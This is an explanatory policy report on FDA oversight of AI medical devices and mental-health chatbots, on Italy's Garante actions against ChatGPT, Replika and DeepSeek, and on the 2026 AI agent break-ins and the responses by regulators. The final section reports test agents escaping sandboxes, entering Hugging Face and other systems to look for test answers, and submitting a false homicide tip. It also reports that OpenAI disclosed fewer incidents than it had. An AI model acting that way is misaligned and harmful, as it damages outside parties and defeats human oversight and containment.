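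For example, a company might sell software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan could let it release versions retrained on images from new brands of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it must apply again. The FDA authorised the first plans of this kind in 2020, before Congress had expressly given it the authority, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) recounts.

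### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Recalls give some indication of how well this review works. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the agency's summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those validated on existing patient data and those validated in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall notice as one event.

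| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Devices with at least one recall | 60 of 950 (6.3%) |
| Recall events | 182, including 109 for errors in diagnosis or measurement |
| Events within a year of clearance | 79 (43.4%) |
| Events still unresolved in November 2024 | 108 (59.3%) |
| Odds of recall with no reported clinical validation | 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) |
| Odds of recall for publicly traded companies | 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6) |

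The share of recalls in the first year was about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the difference may be because the AI list is newer, since a device cleared in 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. The link with missing validation is more worrying because it held after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. In a separate analysis of 903 authorised devices, those with missing information about clinical studies also had more recalls.

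Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. Large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them, so better detection may explain some of the gap. The recall figures also exclude faults that nobody notices, such as a device missing tumours.

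The paper recommends either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Its results support the second option somewhat better. Devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. Some clinical testing appears to be better than none, but devices with prospective trials had no fewer recalls than those tested on existing data.

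A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers, although the researchers took the list of devices and the recalls from FDA records.

### One model, five products

None of the devices on the September 2026 list uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, even though people do use chatbots for medical questions. Suppose a company is considering five ways to sell a language model that can talk with people about their mood.

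| Product | What the company says it does | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Answers questions and helps with writing | Not a device, even if users ask about depression |
| Stress app | Helps people cope with everyday stress | No FDA review if the risk is low and the company makes no claims about a disease |
| Psychiatrist's adviser | Suggests diagnoses from written records and gives the evidence for each | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
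| Voice screener | Detects depression from the sound of a patient's voice | Device, because it analyses a signal from the body to find a disease |
| Depression app | Diagnoses depression in people who download it | Device, and the company needs authorisation first |

If a woman writes that she has felt hopeless for three weeks, sleeps badly and no longer enjoys anything, a general assistant and a depression app could both reply that her symptoms are consistent with major depression and that she should see a doctor. The app's maker would probably have to run a clinical trial before the app could give her that reply, while the assistant's maker would not have to show the FDA anything.

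Companies are already working on both sides of this line. Kintsugi, which screens for depression and anxiety by voice, told the FDA in November 2025 that it was preparing a De Novo application. Slingshot AI offers its chatbot Ash as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems. A single product can also have features on both sides. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalised wellness advice, and the company told MedTech Dive that this required no application to the FDA.

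### The 2025 advisory meeting

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would cover only devices that companies intend for mental health conditions, not broadly available generative AI tools. At the time, the FDA had authorised no such devices that used generative AI.

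The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical language model that imitates a human therapist. In the scenario, a doctor prescribes it for use at home to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Committee members thought it could reach people in rural areas and shorten waiting times. They also worried that it would miss warning signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice or change as the underlying model changed.

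The committee wanted better evidence than many makers of digital therapies have offered. Trials often compare an app with a waiting list, which makes the app look more effective, because almost any attention may help more than none. The committee asked for stronger comparisons and for measures of how well patients function in daily life, as well as their scores on a symptom questionnaire. It also wanted trials to report how often the software failed to detect that a patient was in danger.

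The FDA then asked the committee to consider the same product without a prescription, and the members grew steadily more cautious. They would consider it only for mild cases in people with an existing diagnosis. A version that also diagnosed depression on its own would have to rule out physical illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which the members did not think current systems could do reliably. They considered the riskiest version to be one that diagnosed and treated several conditions in people who simply felt sad. General assistants already do something quite similar when users ask why they feel so low.

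Some of the better evidence at the meeting came from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team had built a chatbot called Therabot. Early versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless answers. The team then wrote its own training material with experts, and in a randomised trial the new version produced strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But staff reviewed all the messages during the trial and stepped in when necessary, so the result is weaker evidence of how an unsupervised chatbot would perform.

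### What the boundary leaves out

Several speakers thought the FDA was examining the wrong products. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous answers about suicide, and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health, according to MedTech Dive. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, criticized the distinction between wellness and medicine. A person may open an app to talk about a bad week and be in crisis before the conversation ends, while the company's description of the app stays the same.

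The boundary also gives companies a reason to promise less. A firm that wants to claim its chatbot treats depression must pay for trials and wait for a decision, while a firm that calls a similar chatbot a companion can start selling at once. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the test case. As a result, patients may have many chatbots to choose from but none that have been tested.

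The usual reply is that the FDA could not review every tool that someone might ask about an illness, since people also consult search engines and library books. The agency has authorised about 1,600 AI devices in three decades, while developers of general assistants may change their models several times a year. Zuckerman herself warned that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible for an agency with so few staff. Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that existing FDA policy deals with the main risks of low-risk wellness products, and that strict new rules would hold back tools that help people who have no therapist.

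This reply is a convincing argument against fully reviewing every assistant, but not all the critics ask for that. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices, with oversight based on risk. Agnew and Ong asked the agency to act against deceptive claims of therapy. It could probably do so under its present powers, because a company that lets its chatbot pose as a licensed therapist gives some evidence of what it intends the product to do. The FTC could pursue the same claim as deception under Section 5.

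Treating ordinary assistants as devices would be much riskier in court. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, arguing that tobacco companies intended nicotine to affect the body even though they made no medical claims. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that power until 2009. A judge applying *Loper Bright* would have no reason to read the FDA's authority more broadly for chatbots.

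### How the FDA might review generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal authority. Covington notes that the paper also leaves open which generative products count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to apply the term "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

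The paper proposes ranking each function of a product on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that explains a blood test result would rank low on the first scale, and one that orders medicine by itself would rank high on both.

The FDA concedes that its usual method of testing may not work for generative AI devices. With older software, it could ask for tests on a representative sample of inputs, but *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's paper as saying that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". The agency is therefore considering benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, an approach modelled loosely on how hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors.

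The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because a regulator learns less from a model passing a medical examination than from a medical student passing it. These examinations work partly because people who can pass them usually have many other abilities that nobody tests. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisory committee that language models had outscored physicians on licensing examinations but failed to recognise impossible questions and answered them confidently.

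The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. It is already trying a version of this in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health products from authorisation while their makers collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen had warned the advisory committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

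### Would approval suit frontier models?

Some bills in Congress would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The main attraction of the FDA's method is that the company has to produce the evidence, which matters most for irreversible harms.

The FDA has more experience approving AI than any other regulator, but it has so far avoided approving general models. It can judge an X-ray program because the program has one purpose, and reviewers can weigh the tumours it finds against those it misses. A frontier model writes software, answers legal questions and helps with chemistry homework, so it has no single intended use on which to base a trial, and it is hard to decide what to approve. Under the approach in its August paper, the FDA would evaluate the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". The foundation model is the general system on which the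 product runs. Model developers could choose to send the agency confidential files about their systems.

A regulator would also struggle to get evidence that a model is safe. A trial of a depression app can recruit people with depression and count how many improve, but no comparable trial can show that a model will never help someone attack a power grid, because that depends on what future attackers will try. A regulator could still require tests for specific dangerous abilities and refuse models that exceed a limit. This would be narrower and more practical than approving models as "safe", though a model might behave differently in the test than in use.

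Approval before sale would also come too late for risks that arise during testing, such as the agent break-ins of summer 2026. A company generally needs the FDA's permission to start a trial of a medical device in patients if the device poses a significant risk to them. A regulator of frontier models could likewise require a safety plan before a company trains or tests an especially capable agent.

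The 510(k) figures illustrate a risk for any such system. A regulator facing hundreds of updates would be tempted to approve, with little review, any model that resembled the last one. But a new model can have the same purpose and interface as its predecessor and be far better at breaking into computers. A change control plan would be safer than a test of similarity if it set limits on measured abilities and required a new application whenever a model exceeded them.

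Lee and colleagues propose clearances that would lapse without confirming data. Such clearances might also work for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer could switch it off when the clearance lapsed. But if the developer had released the weights, the regulator could not recall other people's copies.

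## Italy's data protection authority and chatbots

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la Protezione dei Dati Personali (Garante), ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order halted ChatGPT across the country until it returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices, objection forms and an age check. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

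### Why data protection law covers AI models

The Garante is an independent agency, and the Italian parliament elects its four members. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed personal data since 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. The law has no general exception for public information, so a list of players on a village football club's website is personal data.

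Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, which contain many names, biographies and complaints about other people. Collecting these pages and training a model on them involves processing personal data, as does handling what users type about their health or their employer. The GDPR's general terms cover this processing, although the EU's legislators did not write the law with chatbots in mind. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people inside it.

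A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with the person that requires the data, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The three other bases rarely help a chatbot developer. Developers cannot get consent from everyone mentioned on the web and have no contract with most of those people, so they generally rely on legitimate interest. They must also tell people what they are doing with the data, take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and build safeguards into the product.

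The Garante can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to limit or stop its processing. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so such an order amounts to a ban.

### The emergency order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. The Garante read about it in the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under a procedure for urgent cases. The other members ratified it on 8 April.

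The bug had prompted the inquiry, but the order went much further. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings:

1. OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
2. It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so the data was inaccurate.
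4. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but it did nothing to check their age, which exposed children to unsuitable answers.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian authorities, though he thought it was following all privacy laws, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

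In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, Wery (2023) complained that the Garante's decision was rushed and thinly reasoned, and that it missed the fundamental questions AI raises under the GDPR. That is a fair criticism of the March order, which did not explain how a developer could lawfully train a model on the web, though the Garante was more specific two weeks later.

### What OpenAI had to change

The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out seven measures by the end of the month, with two more to follow. The table combines some of the nine measures in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and sets them beside OpenAI's response.

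| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a fuller privacy policy and linked to it from the login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Provided online forms |
| Correct false information about people or, if that is impossible, erase their data | Accepted requests for erasure and said it was still researching correction |
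| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age | Refused new users who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Introduce proper age verification by 30 September | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check identity documents or estimate age from a selfie |
| Agree on a public information campaign with the Garante and start it by 15 May | Bought newspaper notices and arranged an interview without the Garante's prior agreement |

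ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, so one country's agency changed the product in many others.

Some of the changes were weaker than they sound. A ten-year-old could pass the first age check by typing an earlier year of birth. Correcting false statements about people was also difficult, because a model has no entry for each person that an engineer can look up and edit. OpenAI later told the Garante that when it could not fix a false statement about someone, it would stop that person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

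### The €15 million fine

The inquiry continued after the service came back. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the fine into €9 million for failures over notices, legal basis and age checks, €320,000 for not reporting the March bug to the Garante, and €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, over the information campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

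The Garante found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training ChatGPT before it began processing the data. News reports commonly made the broader claim that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Garante did not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for training on web pages, which is what other developers most needed to know.

OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not foreseen ChatGPT's success, and that it improved its practices as the number of users grew. The Garante answered that the GDPR protects a fundamental right, so a company must comply before it starts processing data, however popular the product turns out to be. It counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and pointed out that the training data might include information about almost anyone in the country.

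### The Court of Rome's ruling

OpenAI appealed, and Rome's ordinary court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, held that by November 2024 the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024 and became the lead authority, less than three weeks after the Garante sent its charges.

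The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that had ended by then and had to hand over only the continuing ones. That was why it had sent Ireland the question of ChatGPT's false statements about people. The judge ruled against the Garante, relying on a non-binding 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Board had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that under the Garante's approach a court would have to study the violations in detail to determine which authority was competent.

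*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the launch period. The judge's rule is clear and easy to apply, which is useful when 27 countries share one law. But under it, a company could launch a product in breach of the GDPR, open an office in another member state during the inquiry and have the case start again there. In principle, the Irish authority can still pursue OpenAI for its conduct in 2022 and 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no authority apart from the Garante had published a final decision on that period.

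The court's full reasoning came out on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante had said in March that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the reasoning. The Italian courts have not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's training, notices or age checks were lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

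The ruling leaves the emergency power largely intact. The judge noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, although the GDPR limits these to three months. The Garante keeps its full powers against a company with no European establishment.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Garante stopped Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, before it stopped ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika. Luka did not check users' ages, and the Garante was concerned about the effect of the chatbot's replies on children and emotionally fragile people. It also found no valid legal basis for the processing, because children could not make the contract Luka seemed to rely on. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

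The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind the service what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum notes.

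In July 2026 the Garante took a milder approach to Character.AI, a service where users, some of them minors, create and talk to virtual characters. It fined the operator €158,000 for inadequate notices, weak protection of minors and a late assessment of the service's privacy risks, according to the news agency report *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

In each of the three emergency cases, the Garante had grounds to act because the company had no adequate notice, legal basis or age check, or would not answer questions. It did not have to prove that the chatbot had injured someone. This is a large part of why it could act within days, when an American agency might have spent months collecting evidence of harm.

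### The search for a common European view

Other data protection authorities, including those of Spain, France and Poland, opened inquiries into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but none of them blocked it. In April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate the work. Its report of May 2024 gave only preliminary views because the inquiries were still open. One view was that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible, which creates a problem for any company whose model invents facts about people.

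The authorities also disagreed about whether a finished model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, because it holds only numerical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, someone who runs a model need not consider how its developer trained it. The Irish authority asked the Board for a common answer, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

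The Board rejected any general rule on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data with prompts, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. For example, if a developer trains a model on a forum where a nurse once posted her home address, and users can get the model to repeat it, the model contains personal data and the GDPR applies to it. The model may be anonymous if the developer has tested it against serious attempts at extraction and they all failed. The US Copyright Office takes much the same view of memorised works.

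The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training. The developer must name a real and lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh the effect on the people concerned, including whether they could reasonably have expected this use. For example, someone who writes on a public blog might expect it more than someone whose details a stranger posted.

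A business that uses another company's model should make an appropriate check on how the developer built it. If an unlawfully trained model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the original breach does not make that use unlawful. If it is not, an authority may order the developer to delete the data or, in an extreme case, the model itself.

The opinion gives the authorities common questions, but each still decides what counts as a serious extraction test or a reasonable expectation. They also enforce the law differently. The Irish authority has preferred negotiation. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case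 produced a fine, but both changed how a company trained its models. The Garante's ban on ChatGPT changed training mainly for people who filled in a form.

### What the ban did to programmers

The ban came without warning and applied to one country, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on the anonymity network Tor also indicated that many more Italians were using tools to get around the block.

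*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, found a more complicated result using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The later paper is the better guide to the ban's effect because its sample is much larger and the earlier estimate of a fall by half rests on two days of data. Neither paper supports the idea that the ban did lasting damage to Italian software, though a longer ban, or one imposed now that programmers depend on AI far more, could easily do more harm.

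OpenAI blocked people who appeared to be in Italy, so anyone who could make their connection appear to come from France, for example, could keep using the chatbot. This evasion matters more for safety because the block kept out casual users better than determined ones, and a person planning a cyberattack is likely to be determined.

### Privacy and safety

The GDPR requires the Garante to protect people from misuse of their data, which partly overlaps with keeping them safe. The Garante used the law to draw attention to the risk that chatbots pose to children well before most governments had considered it. But it can act only on harms that involve personal data. If ChatGPT falsely says that a named man is a convicted murderer, the Garante can treat the claim as inaccurate personal data. The accuracy rule would not cover wrong advice about the dose of a medicine, because that information is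 not about a person.

Data protection law leaves a wider gap around dangerous abilities. A developer could train a model on chemistry papers with every name removed, give its users perfect privacy notices and still sell them instructions for making a nerve agent. None of the Garante's nine demands concerned what a user might do with ChatGPT's help, or whether OpenAI could control its models. The European Commission is partly responsible for those questions under the AI Act. The Garante's order also did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable models in the United States.

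Data protection law also affects how a company watches for misuse. OpenAI told the Garante that legitimate interest was its legal basis for processing users' data to prevent fraud, crime and abuse of its services. This basis seems sound, but a company that reads conversations to catch someone planning a poisoning must still justify how much it reads and how long it keeps the data.

The Garante defends its intervention by arguing that the violations would otherwise have lasted longer. OpenAI gave this argument some support at a hearing in April 2024, when it said that the authority's instructions had helped it improve data protection in its models. OpenAI had reason to be polite because it faced a fine, but the changes were real. Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the effect of regulatory pressure when it argues that OpenAI would not otherwise have made the changes or set up a European establishment.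 OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and says it had let users object to training on their conversations since ChatGPT's launch. The Garante can claim credit much more convincingly for the age check and for the objection form for people who had never used ChatGPT, because it demanded both on 11 April and OpenAI had introduced them by the end of the month.

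## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the authorities that responded

Several authorities responded when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, whereas Italy's Garante had acted alone when it stopped ChatGPT. By mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a White House task force, California's attorney general and the European Commission had all taken up the incidents. Only the Commission was enforcing a statute written for AI, and lawyers dispute whether that statute covers testing. Securities and antitrust law were also involved, although neither has much to do with containing an AI agent.

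### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Before releasing a new model, a developer often has agents attack practice computers to learn how much the model could help a criminal. The practice computers should be in a sandbox, an environment with no route to anyone else's systems.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that agents running on its experimental models had left a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents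 until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and added a fourth case in September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Google reported incidents too, and OpenAI's agents also reached American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In October Anthropic reported that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia.

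| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | FTC | Opened an inquiry into AI companies | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
| September | California attorney general | Opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on the 30th | State investigative powers |
| 29 September | White House | Signed an accord with six companies | None, as the accord is voluntary |
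| 30 September | FTC | Confirmed its inquiry | Section 5 |
| 4 October | White House | Announced the Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over his own officials |
| By 14 October | European Commission | Sent formal requests for information | EU AI Act |
| 14 October | FTC | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Section 5 |
| 26 October | FTC | Demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | Section 5 |
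| 16 November | California attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law |

### The FTC and the White House

Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that the FTC had begun its inquiry before the Hugging Face attack. The FTC is also investigating the evaluator METR. It has little power to punish a nonprofit but can demand evidence from almost anyone, so METR may matter more as a witness than as a target.

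The document demands of 14 October run to more than 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

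Meanwhile, the White House was asking the companies to police themselves. On 29 September President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, runs. Its vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and it is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, Lau and colleagues report.

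The Force soon told AI companies to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Force has no evident statutory power to punish a company that keeps quiet, though Axios called the instruction a mandate. Ferguson's other job, at the FTC, could supply some of that power, because the FTC can treat it as deception if a company tells its customers that it follows the accord and then skips the audits. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what regulators have heard. This is good advice for a company, but companies that follow it may promise less.

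Ferguson's two roles also make the investigation less independent. The president can dismiss him, and he helps run the president's AI programme. When the FTC confirmed the demands for testimony, it named only Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk and has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC may have good reasons for naming only Anthropic.

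### Could the FTC call a containment failure unfair?

The FTC has not announced a legal theory. Its interest in marketing materials suggests a deception claim, but the people whose systems the agents entered may never have read OpenAI's marketing. An unfairness claim fits their situation better. As in its Rite Aid case, the Commission would have to show actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

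The practice here would be testing hacking-capable models in a poorly isolated environment without monitoring them closely enough. The obvious victims are Hugging Face and the owners of the five datasets. Victims can be businesses and need not be the company's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a website that let fraudsters create cheques on the bank accounts of people who had no dealings with the site. The court counted the time and trouble these people spent getting their money back as harm, even where a bank eventually refunded it.

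This precedent matters because the known losses from the break-ins look modest. A small injury to many people can be substantial. For example, if a break-in forced 20,000 customers of a hosting service to spend half an hour each replacing passwords, they would lose 10,000 hours in total. Five datasets are a much weaker basis for a case, and the FTC would have to learn what was in them. The agency could also argue that worse injury was likely, using evidence that OpenAI had lost control of agents many times.

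It is probably easiest to prove that the victims could not have avoided the harm. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know OpenAI was running a test and that the agents exploited a previously undiscovered weakness. Hugging Face's customers had even less chance to protect themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have their strongest argument when a judge weighs the benefits against the injury. Testing whether a model can hack is a safety measure, and consumers benefit when a developer finds a dangerous ability before criminals do. But the Commission could reply that it objects to the weak isolation, not the testing. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel chain's poor protection of card details, an appeals court treated this part of the unfairness test as a comparison of costs. Suppose better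 isolation would cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent a break-in that would do $20 million of damage. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 10 percent, the expected damage is $2 million, less than the isolation would cost. If the chance is 50 percent, it is $10 million, and failing to improve the isolation looks unfair.

A company's record therefore matters a great deal. If OpenAI missed signs of escape for weeks, as California alleges, the FTC has a respectable case. The FTC would find it harder to condemn a single misconfigured test. The legal test also suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare, enormous ones that worry many safety researchers, because a judge may not accept that a catastrophe was "likely" when nothing like it has happened.

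The remedies would be limited even if the FTC won. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court stopped it from suing directly in federal court for refunds. It can impose an order, often for 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. But the order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to keep a "reasonable" security programme, because the company could not know what that required. The FTC would therefore have to specify how to contain an agent, and it has few engineers who could do so. It might borrow from the voluntary practices that other federal agencies published in October.

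The Commission can also ask a judge to halt a practice while it prepares a case, but only if the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A developer that had already closed the gap in its sandbox could argue that the danger had passed.

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that apply to almost any business. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that many people share. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", rather than a case of a machine running amok, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.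 He also alleges that its promises of strict control misled customers and the public.

OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The two totals may reflect different definitions of an incident, but a gap that large needs explaining. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

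OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The fact that other laboratories found the same problem would not excuse OpenAI if its precautions were poor, but it does raise the question of why California has sued only one company.

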